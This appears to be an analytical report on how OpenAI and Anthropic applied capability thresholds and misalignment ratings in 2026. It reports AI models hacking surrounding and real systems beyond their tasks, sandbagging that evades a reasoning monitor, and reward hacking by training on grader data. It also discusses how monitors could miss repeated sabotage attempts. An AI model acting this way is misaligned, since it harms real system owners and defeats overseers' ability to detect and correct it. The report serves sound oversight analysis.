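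After the break-in, OpenAI built tests in which a model could attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without its production safeguards, Sol attempted this 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra, the higher-rated model, behaved better, so a rating based on skill alone would have ranked the two models' risk of this kind of accident in the wrong order. OpenAI later warned that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

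### The evidence for rating Astra Critical

GPT-5 had scored 27% on OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag exercises, but a year later they were no use for judging Astra. OpenAI retired them, along with CVE-Bench, because models had saturated both. Astra's perfect score on the newer ExploitBench was also hard to interpret, because OpenAI suspected that the model remembered some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled another known flaw and used that to take control.

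OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another internal test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software resembling those OpenAI uses for containment, while Sol broke through one. Astra also solved 99.2% of a set of privately written reverse-engineering problems within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

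The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its work. Astra could run up to 64 assistants in parallel. It broke out of a browser in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the products' names.

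In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges using real software and hardware, and Sol solved 34. The testing uncovered previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that let an outsider read and change any data in a widely used system. On CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none of the challenges in February, Sol solved 6 of 10 at least once and Astra solved 9. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges.

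OpenAI could have used that last finding to keep Astra at High. The definition of Critical refers to exploits of all severity levels in "many" hardened critical systems, and the company's own experts had described successes against one browser and one operating system. A strict reader might have required successes against more systems. OpenAI instead judged the evidence as a whole and accepted the more burdensome rating. Anthropic had interpreted an unclear phrase in its threshold for novel weapons in a way that kept its model below that threshold. The two cases involve different dangers and evidence, but Astra's is a clear example of a developer that didn't use vague wording to avoid a higher level.

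OpenAI's tests of Astra also made any later finding that a similar model is below a threshold harder to trust. Such a finding depends on the model doing its best and failing, so OpenAI tested whether Astra could fail on purpose without being caught. When testers told it to underperform and hide the fact, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge. The same monitor had caught nearly all of Sol's. Astra didn't hide its reasoning in this way when testers merely mentioned the monitor, so the result shows only that it can do so when told to. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert underperformance reliably. This doesn't weaken the Critical rating, which rests on things Astra did.

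### A pause of weeks and a release after two days

OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. It held back larger runs for longer and continued smaller ones under stricter controls. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. Ten days later, with the new requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large run that it had paused, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. The runs it held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so they didn't delay the version that customers received in September.

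The rating was only part of the reason for the pause. OpenAI said it slowed down because of both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. Yet it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), which described the pause as the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety. Without the attack, a warning about Astra might have led to a shorter pause or none, but the effects of the attack and the evidence about Astra can't be separated.

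It is easier to credit OpenAI for its openness. The company announced its doubts the morning after reaching them, before it had a confirmed finding or a product to sell. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a White House official's statement that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. The article said this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Twelve days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) was less favorable, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic were both restricting or delaying some work but that neither was stopping.

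Under its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. On 7 August that promise didn't strictly apply, because OpenAI had failed to rule out the Critical level but hadn't confirmed it. On 1 September it confirmed the level and, in the same announcement, described the required safeguards and declared them sufficient, so the promise to halt never took effect.

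This could suggest that the precaution worked, because OpenAI used the 25 days of uncertainty to build what it would need if the answer was yes. But OpenAI also wrote the standard while preparing the product that had to meet it. If OpenAI had revised the framework first, as it once expected to, outsiders could have examined the standard in advance.

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it release a Critical model once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, the same test it applies to High. The two-day gap before release therefore looks worse than it is if one takes Critical to mean "too dangerous to release", as Axios described the level in December 2025. The original framework of December 2023 set a firmer limit. Under it, OpenAI would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, on a scale that ran up to "critical". A model with Astra's skills might still have passed if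 its safeguards were good enough, but OpenAI would have had to score the remaining risk and publicly defend calling it medium.

The product that went on sale was also more restricted than the one the experts tested, and ordinary customers don't get the configuration that produced the strongest results. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, selected organisations received the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow within days. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with Sol's 59%. About one in twelve requests still got past the model, leaving the classifiers and account checks to catch them.

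On the evidence about Astra alone, OpenAI escalated quickly, and at real expense. The argument that it escalated late rests on the months before, when it kept Sol at High after the July attack and applied weaker protection inside the company than outside it. The haste came at the end, when the UK AI Security Institute had only limited time with Astra and could not finish testing how well monitors would work while the model carried out long tasks. OpenAI declared its safeguards, including those monitors, sufficient on the Tuesday, and the model was on its way to customers by the Thursday.

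## Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research

AI developers use their own models to build the next ones. A model that could do most of this work might speed up progress so much that dangerous abilities appeared faster than anyone could test for them. Anthropic's policy includes a capability threshold meant to detect this early. Between November 2025 and August 2026, the company judged at least six models against the threshold and found that none had crossed it, but it repeatedly warned that this was getting harder to show.

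### Replacing an entry-level researcher

A model would cross the original threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic called this a very high threshold in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Doing most of the researcher's short tasks would not be enough, because the job also requires reliable work on long, loosely defined projects. Anthropic also had a lower checkpoint, for software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and a higher threshold, AI R&D-5, for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

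Declaring AI R&D-4 would have required fairly little of Anthropic. The threshold called for ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case identifying the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how Anthropic had reduced them. AI R&D-5 called for much more, including security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model's weights.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to write such a case for every more capable model, so that its compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgment. It prepared one for Opus 4.6 and compared this step to its decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 before it had proof that the model required it. Any delay in declaring that a model had reached AI R&D-4 therefore had little effect on the safeguards, but it affected what outsiders learned, because the official finding remained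 that no model had crossed the threshold.

| Model | Date | Anthropic's finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Not crossed, but increasingly difficult to rule out | Lack of a researcher's broad problem-solving skills |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Not crossed, but in a "gray zone" | Survey of 16 staff |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model | Everyday use inside Anthropic |
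| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | No advance beyond Anthropic's most capable model | Comparison with that model |
| Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2 | August 2026 | Not crossed | Estimated speed-up below twofold, and a test of diagnosing research problems |

Anthropic had reworded the threshold by April, so the later findings answer a different question from the earlier ones.

### Tests that no longer rule anything out

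Anthropic had built a set of small research tasks to show when a model was safely below AI R&D-4. As with its automated weapons tests, a model's failure was much better evidence than a pass. For most of the tasks, Anthropic estimated how long a human expert would need to reach a given result.

One task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that controls how a chip carries out a calculation. Anthropic estimated that a person would need about an hour to make it 4 times faster, 8 hours to make it 200 times faster, and 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. It set the threshold at 100 times. Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster at best with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Changing the scaffold moved the same model's result from just below the 8-hour mark to far above the 40-hour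 mark, and Anthropic acknowledged that its tools might be limiting the model's measured abilities.

In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared three models on the jobs that still told them apart:

| Job | Mark | Expert time | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | 300× | 40 hours | 252× | 190× (427× with the experimental scaffold) | 399× |
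| Forecast a time series (lower error is better) | 5.3 | 40 hours | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speed up language-model training | 4× | 4–8 hours | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Train a four-legged robot to move | 12 | 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Write a compiler for a new programming language | 90% | 40 hours | 69% | 66% | 77% |
| Scaled-down Anthropic research projects | 0.6 | not given | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

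The research projects in the last row most resembled the work of an Anthropic researcher. Anthropic had set the mark for these projects low enough that any score below it would rule out AI R&D-4, while a score above it would mean the model needed closer scrutiny. Opus 4.5 had already passed that mark by 0.004. Of the three 40-hour marks, Opus 4.6 beat only the kernel mark, and only with the experimental scaffold. Mythos Preview beat two with the standard scaffold and missed the compiler mark.

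Mythos Preview also cheated in two new ways. In the training job, it moved the work outside the timed part of the program, and in the forecasting job, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the runs it flagged and had people check the top scores.

In February Anthropic concluded that most of these tests no longer provided useful evidence and said it would probably stop using them. This was reasonable, since they were never designed to prove that a model had crossed the threshold. But if a developer counts a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety and drops the tests that its models pass, its tests can never lead it to raise its risk level. For Opus 4.6, that decision would have depended mainly on the opinion of Anthropic's staff.

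### What sixteen members of staff thought

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their area within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that fitted poorly with their optimism. At least one doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, states that "None of the participants believed" the model met the threshold.

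That was not quite accurate. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly said the model fell short. Anthropic had told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR suggested reporting instead that one participant had not directly answered the question and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50%. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

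Following up only the alarming answers can bias a survey even if everyone is honest. Suppose that 8 of 16 staff think replacement is likely and 8 think it unlikely, but a confusing question leads two people on each side to tick the wrong box. The mistakes cancel out, so the survey still shows 8 against 8. If the organisers call everyone back, they correct all four mistakes and the result stays the same. If they call back only the people who ticked "likely", they correct just two of the mistakes and the result becomes 6 against 10. If the conversation also persuades two of the remaining six to soften their view, it becomes 4 against 12.

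Anthropic followed up with the five but not with the eleven. If several of the five had misunderstood the question, some of the eleven may have misunderstood it too. The example doesn't show that many of Anthropic's staff thought the model could replace a researcher. METR saw summaries of the conversations, found no reason to suspect strong pressure, and called the follow-up a minor problem.

A more serious problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people would have had to choose it whether they put the chance at 1% or 49%. By the escalation formula, a developer should escalate at 4.8% if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Even a perfectly conducted survey with these answers therefore could not have shown whether Anthropic should escalate.

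The survey's wording may also have encouraged cautious answers. Its title referred to the ASL-4 decision, and its introduction called the survey a main input to that decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might lead people to understate the model's abilities.

Sixteen people is also a small sample. If one in six of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Anthropic had chosen its sample to include people who did not use the model heavily, because heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. But it acknowledged that people who rarely use a model know less about what it can do. METR was especially doubtful that such people could judge how much better the model would perform with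 improved tools.

The participants' comments were more informative than the count. They said the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work and sometimes finished a week-long task in under a day with some human guidance. But they also said it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of context in large codebases. Anthropic also reviewed its staff's real work and found many tasks the model had failed that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This is better evidence than the survey result that the model could not replace such a researcher, though Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks.

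### METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument

METR reviewed the claim in the February Risk Report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR agreed, but in the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's published evidence.

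METR was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. Anthropic could not have known in February what those months would show. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic got the answer right, but weaker evidence that Anthropic had sufficient grounds for that answer when it released the model.

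The review also took about two months. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic both versions of its review on 27 April and published them on 8 May. By then Anthropic had a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. Anthropic could have vetoed publication under the terms of this pilot, but METR published the review without redactions.

METR's most important objection was that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, Anthropic would still need researchers to choose what to study, but its research might move several times faster. The policy in force in February already covered models that could "otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, yet the Risk Report focused almost entirely on arguing that Opus 4.6 could not automate that work. It addressed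 acceleration only with a low-confidence estimate that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

METR also questioned Anthropic's use of AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other sciences. It thought Anthropic was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing different sciences. If a model could automate some dangerous part of biology first, a test based on AI research would miss it.

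### Did Mythos Preview accelerate research?

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for Mythos Preview, asking 18 people. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would again reduce these numbers, but it held none. In both surveys, five people initially gave an answer that might cause concern. The first system card reported their original answers but left all five out of its final count of 0 out of 16. The second included them, so comparing the two final counts would exaggerate the change in opinion.

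Anthropic also began to measure acceleration directly. It used results from hundreds of tests on about 300 models to give each model a single capability score, then compared how fast its best models' scores had risen before and after a chosen date. Depending on the date, the later pace was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, and most of that range is above the doubling named in the threshold. However, few tests were hard enough for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain, and the trend was estimated from a small number of models.

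The threshold counts only acceleration that comes from automating research. Anthropic gave several reasons to think the faster pace had other causes. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said AI had not helped them significantly. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but could not publish the details, though it shared more with outside reviewers. It also pointed out that earlier models had helped to build Mythos Preview, so the faster pace before its release could not show what Mythos Preview would contribute.

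In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had investigated only claims of success, which could bias its assessment. Like the follow-up to the earlier survey, these investigations could correct overestimates of the model's abilities but would not uncover contributions that everyone had overlooked.

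Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic argued that research as a whole sped up by much less, because testing promising ideas still takes a lot of computing power and extra research effort brings diminishing returns. It estimated that the overall speed-up was below twofold, and that reaching twofold through staff productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large.

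A simple formula shows how much depends on that estimate. Let U be the gain in researchers' productivity and e the elasticity, which measures how strongly progress responds to it:

speed-up in progress = U^e

If progress doubles only when productivity rises fortyfold, the elasticity e is log 2 / log 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain in productivity then speeds up progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3 times. If e were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace of progress and the model would reach the threshold. Anthropic did not publish its elasticity, and its real calculation may be more complicated. But someone who accepts the productivity figure and thinks computing power limits research less than Anthropic believes could conclude that the model does reach the threshold.

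METR's doubts about whether staff can judge AI's effect on their work also apply to the fourfold figure. If staff overestimated that effect, Anthropic's conclusion is better supported than it appears.

### The case that the threshold is still some way off

Anthropic's main argument is that its staff use the model every day, try to automate their work with it, and find that it is not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgment after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic conceded that the basis for this judgment was hard to make clear to outsiders, because the model does so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a test.

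In one of its examples of the problem, a user asked whether Anthropic's own software interface would accept two user messages in a row. Mythos Preview gave two confident but contradictory answers, backing the second with an outdated passage from memory. The user then asked it to run a quick test, which settled the matter. In another example, Mythos Preview finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. A researcher who worked like this would need constant supervision.

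Anthropic selected these examples from reports of problems, so they show what kinds of mistakes the model makes but not how often it makes them. Human researchers also chase lucky results. The argument is most convincing as an explanation of how a model can score well on tests and still do poor research. The tests score a model on its best result, but a researcher who sometimes invents facts can waste a week of a colleague's time, even if their other work is brilliant.

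An outside test gave similar results. The testers asked Mythos Preview to rediscover the five insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research. It found four, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But Mythos Preview was overconfident, tested its hypotheses too little and judged its own ideas poorly. The testers cautioned that the task was unusually easy to automate because the model could check its progress quickly. But they had also limited the model's time, so it might have done better with more.

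Before METR published its review, Anthropic had also addressed the possibility of acceleration without full automation. Its model developers already have ample talent and computing power, so it expected a doubling to require either a model that could replace many senior researchers or one with extraordinary skill in a few areas central to AI research. It thought its staff would readily notice such skill. This makes hidden acceleration less likely, but a gradual speed-up across many ordinary tasks would be harder to notice than a single exceptional ability.

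### Below twofold in August

By August Anthropic had changed its account. According to Benzinga, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Mowshowitz describes the estimate as not quite twofold. The remaining dispute was over the size of the speedup.

In August 2026, Anthropic rated this risk "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for readers interested in cybersecurity, says that the rating had not changed but that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in it. However, the summary table in Anthropic's February report had rated the risk "very low", though one passage in that report called it "low". The August rating was higher than the one in that table, although Anthropic still found that no model had crossed the threshold.

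Anthropic's coding figures had also risen sharply. Tom's Hardware reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. On Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time, up 50 percentage points in six months. These figures weaken an argument based on the model's trouble with vague instructions. They don't show that research was moving eight times as fast, because engineers can produce more code without learning more.

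Anthropic called the strongest model in the August report Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release it. Keeping a model private limits misuse by customers but does little to reduce the risk this threshold covers, because Anthropic's own staff can still use the model to speed up their research.

Anthropic assessed Model 2 with a new test, CoBench, which measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. On the rest, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

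Model 2's score is 22 points below the 85% mark. It improved on Mythos 5 by 12.5 points, and two more gains of that size would take a model past the mark. Two scores are too few to establish a trend, and Mythos 5 did worse than the older Mythos Preview even though Anthropic had removed the problems Mythos Preview handled best. Finding the cause of a known problem is also only part of a researcher's job, which includes deciding which problems to work on. Still, the 85% mark is useful because Anthropic chose it before any of its models had come near it. If a model reaches that score and Anthropic again decides that the test is no longer informative, outsiders can judge that decision against a written standard.

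Mowshowitz accepts that Claude can't yet replace Anthropic's whole research staff, but he thinks the company is a good part of the way there. He reports that many engineers were starting to say AI might replace junior employees within several months. To him, the mistakes Anthropic described seem no worse than a junior employee's. If he is right, a model could meet the original threshold well before the current one, which involves the entire research staff.

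Anthropic also looked for acceleration in other fields, the kind of evidence METR had said was missing. One robotics expert it interviewed estimated that AI was speeding up research in that field by about 10%. Experts in biotechnology saw little effect so far because physical lab work was still the bottleneck. These findings support Anthropic's view that AI research will accelerate first, though a single expert's estimate for robotics is weak evidence.

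Anthropic put the threshold at a doubling to get an early warning of the danger that worries it most, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI so quickly that a single year brings a thousandfold to ten-billionfold effective scale-up. Because a doubling would only be an early warning, declaring it a few months late might do little direct harm. The main loss would be preparation time, and that loss would be greater if the feedback loop were already starting.

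Anthropic also has a new reason to avoid declaring the threshold crossed. In February, AI R&D-4 required little more than a written argument. Anthropic now plans to finish several demanding projects before a model reaches the threshold, including ambitious new security research and complete logs of all critical AI development, with AI checking the logs for threats. If the projects fell behind, declaring the threshold crossed would reveal that Anthropic had missed its own target.

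### Faster progress without a measured speed-up

Some outside evidence supports Anthropic's uncertainty. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* says that Anthropic may be driving an acceleration but that it is too early to tell. A blog post titled *AI hallucinating misleading information* says that the August report shows capabilities growing faster than linearly, but that this falls short of the policy's definition of a doubling.

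Anthropic expects much more automation soon. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), its co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Anthropic's February statement about Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence of a predictable lag, because it concerned a model the company was already releasing rather than a future one. Anthropic said that the margin between Opus 4.6 and the AI R&D-4 threshold was unclear, and that it expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross it. Two months later, Anthropic had a far stronger model and a different threshold, so it never had to say whether that expectation had come true.

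## Anthropic's wording on misalignment risk, from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also rates misalignment, the risk that a model will act on aims its developers didn't intend. Between October 2025 and August 2026, it changed the wording of this rating from "very low, but not fully negligible" to "low".

The harm would mostly be indirect. A model that writes much of Anthropic's code might quietly weaken safety research, plant flaws for a later model to exploit, corrupt training data, or copy its own weights to computers outside the company. Anthropic's early reports called this sabotage, and the August report called it misalignment in high-stakes settings.

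| Date | Anthropic's words | What the rating covered |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" | Mainly Opus 4 |
| 11 February 2026 | "very low but not negligible" | Opus 4.6 |
| Later in February 2026 | "very low but not negligible" | The whole company, mainly Opus 4.6 |
| 7 April 2026 | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Mythos Preview |
| 14 August 2026 | "low" | The whole company as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2 |
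| After August 2026 | "low rather than very low" | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |

### The evidence for "very low"

The first rating came from a practice run for the written case about misalignment that AI R&D-4 would require. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. An internal review team and METR endorsed the rating, though they doubted some of the arguments. Anthropic explained that the evidence mainly covered the period up to 20 August, so the rating was about ten weeks old when it was published. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also meant the rating to apply to future models within a specified scope.

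In February Anthropic gave a stronger model, Opus 4.6, almost the same rating. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* argued that Anthropic's training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. Tests had found no such goals in Opus 4.6, and the report considered the model very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests. It added that the model's limited ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans would make ambitious sabotage very difficult. Anthropic also had Opus 4.5 score each training task from 0 to 100 for whether it might reward a model for seeking power. No task that Opus 4.5 managed to score got more than 18.

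Anthropic based part of its case on Opus 4.6's similarity in training and ability to Opus 4.5, which customers had used widely without any sign that it was pursuing hidden goals. Anthropic warned that this argument couldn't show in advance that all its future models would be safe, because it depended on the previous model not being dramatically less capable. It also reported a moderate increase in "over-eager" behaviour when Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen.

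Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave the continuity argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between earlier releases. Anthropic had also tried to create misaligned models on purpose, to see how easily its training could go wrong, but those experiments used much weaker models. It had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought these errors posed no significant safety risk with Mythos Preview but reflected a standard of rigour that would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

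Some of the new evidence was reassuring. Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, and the company's monitoring had improved. Anthropic decided that the risk was higher than before but still "very low".

Anthropic changed what it was rating between February and April. In February it rated the chance that a model would contribute to later "catastrophic" outcomes, and in April the chance that it would contribute to "significantly harmful" ones. The April wording covers more outcomes, so it could raise the rating even if the model were no more dangerous. But the April definition also excluded honest mistakes, although February's had included innocent mistakes in high-stakes work. The April report also left out sabotage through customers' use, because few outsiders had access to the model.

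### How Anthropic reached "low"

The August report divides misalignment by whether Anthropic knows about it and how widely it appears. The known kind includes models that push past restrictions to finish a task, and Anthropic expects little catastrophic harm from it. The company considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe unknown misalignment in nearly everything it does. It is less sure about misalignment that appears only in certain situations, which tests may not cover, but it again expects little harm from it.

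Anthropic then argues that its safeguards would probably stop most catastrophic harm from known or situational misalignment, because a model would probably have to try more than once and monitoring would probably catch at least one attempt. If monitoring has a 30% chance of catching each attempt and the chances are independent, it has an 83% chance of catching at least one of five attempts. The calculation fails if the model has found a gap in the monitoring, since it can then try repeatedly without being detected. For unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe.

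Much of the case depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight. If they had such abilities, clean test results and months of uneventful use would be much less reassuring. Anthropic concludes that misalignment is "very unlikely" from four lines of evidence, each of which it describes as making misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they fail for different reasons, but a model that could fool its overseers would undermine more than one of these four.

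Together, the claims pointed to a very low risk, and Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support that rating. It chose "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain in general. On 30 July it had disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside company had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, in a test that deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When Anthropic published the August report, it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of those runs.

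Raising the rating for general uncertainty is reasonable, because an estimate should allow for the argument behind it being wrong. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 10% if it has a serious flaw. With a 5% chance of such a flaw, the total risk is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. If the incidents raised the chance of a flaw to 20%, the total would more than triple to about 2.1%, even though Anthropic had not changed any of its detailed claims. A small loss of confidence in the method can therefore matter more than the details of the argument.

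Anthropic kept the rating at "low" in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and gave the same explanation.

### Was the change foreseeable in April?

In its April report, Anthropic came close to predicting that the risk would rise. It wrote that it would "need to accelerate" its work on safeguards to keep risks low. It expected more capable models and considered its current rigour too weak for them. Readers who doubted that the company could tighten its processes in time had good reason to expect a higher rating for its next models.

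Anthropic did disclose more errors in August, and Mowshowitz highlights several. It had exposed models' written reasoning to grading, which may teach a model to hide its intentions, and had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. In another case, agents with access to sensitive resources had run without restrictions or monitoring.

The behaviour in the hacking tests wasn't entirely new either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic says it had described both problems in earlier system cards. The April report also mentioned misaligned actions "in service of completing difficult tasks", but concluded that this did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm.

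That makes the direction of the August change easier to predict than its timing. The warnings about more capable models were forecasts of growing risk, which a developer that raises its risk levels promptly would also make. Anthropic did raise its assessment in April when Mythos Preview arrived, though only by adding "higher than for previous models". The incidents also gave Anthropic new information. It already knew that a model sometimes breaks rules to finish a task, but not that one had broken into a stranger's computer.

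The timing is still odd. According to Axios, Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" from Model 2 on many internal tasks, but not a leap like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, which had left the rating at "very low". If Anthropic had given more weight in April to the errors it had just found, it might have had enough general uncertainty to say "low" then, because its own example of flawed processes was a reason to suspect flaws it hadn't found.

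Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth break-in by a Claude model, which happened in January with an early version of Opus 4.6, possibly before any of the 2026 ratings. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, because its first search had missed those transcripts. When the company rated Opus 4.6 in February, it therefore did not know that an early version had gained unauthorised access to a real system.

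The martingale test would miss this delay because it was in looking for evidence, rather than in reacting to evidence already known. It isn't clear that the incident alone would have changed the February rating. Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned but says they stayed "within a narrow scope", because the models were still trying to solve the exercises they were given. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm and still attacked.

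Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found no other incident as serious as the four. That should have removed some of the uncertainty that pushed the rating up, although the search relied on a Claude model to judge the behavior of other Claude models.

### What "low" means without a number

Anthropic's documents don't clearly distinguish "low" from "very low" risk. The February Risk Report rated the risk from sabotage as "very low but not negligible", then concluded that risks were "low" for all four dangers it covered. In June Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, changing the summary's rating of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Seven weeks later, in August, it raised the rating to "low".

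The scale also doesn't distinguish between risks of different scope. In February Anthropic used the same phrase for Opus 4.6 and for the company as a whole, although the risk from all its models together must be at least as large as the risk from one of them. The difference may have been tiny, because Opus 4.6 was the model Anthropic used most internally, but the wording couldn't show how large it was.

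Anthropic said in February that it was prioritising sabotage that might, for example, raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by 50% or more, but it gave no figure for the probability of such sabotage. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe from all other causes is 10%, so that successful sabotage would raise it to 15%. A 0.1% chance of successful sabotage then adds 1 in 20,000 to the chance of a catastrophe, and a 1% chance adds 1 in 2,000. Many people would call both 0.1% and 1% "very low", so the probability of sabotage could rise tenfold without changing the rating. An increase from 0.9% to 1.1% would change the rating if Anthropic drew the line at 1%.

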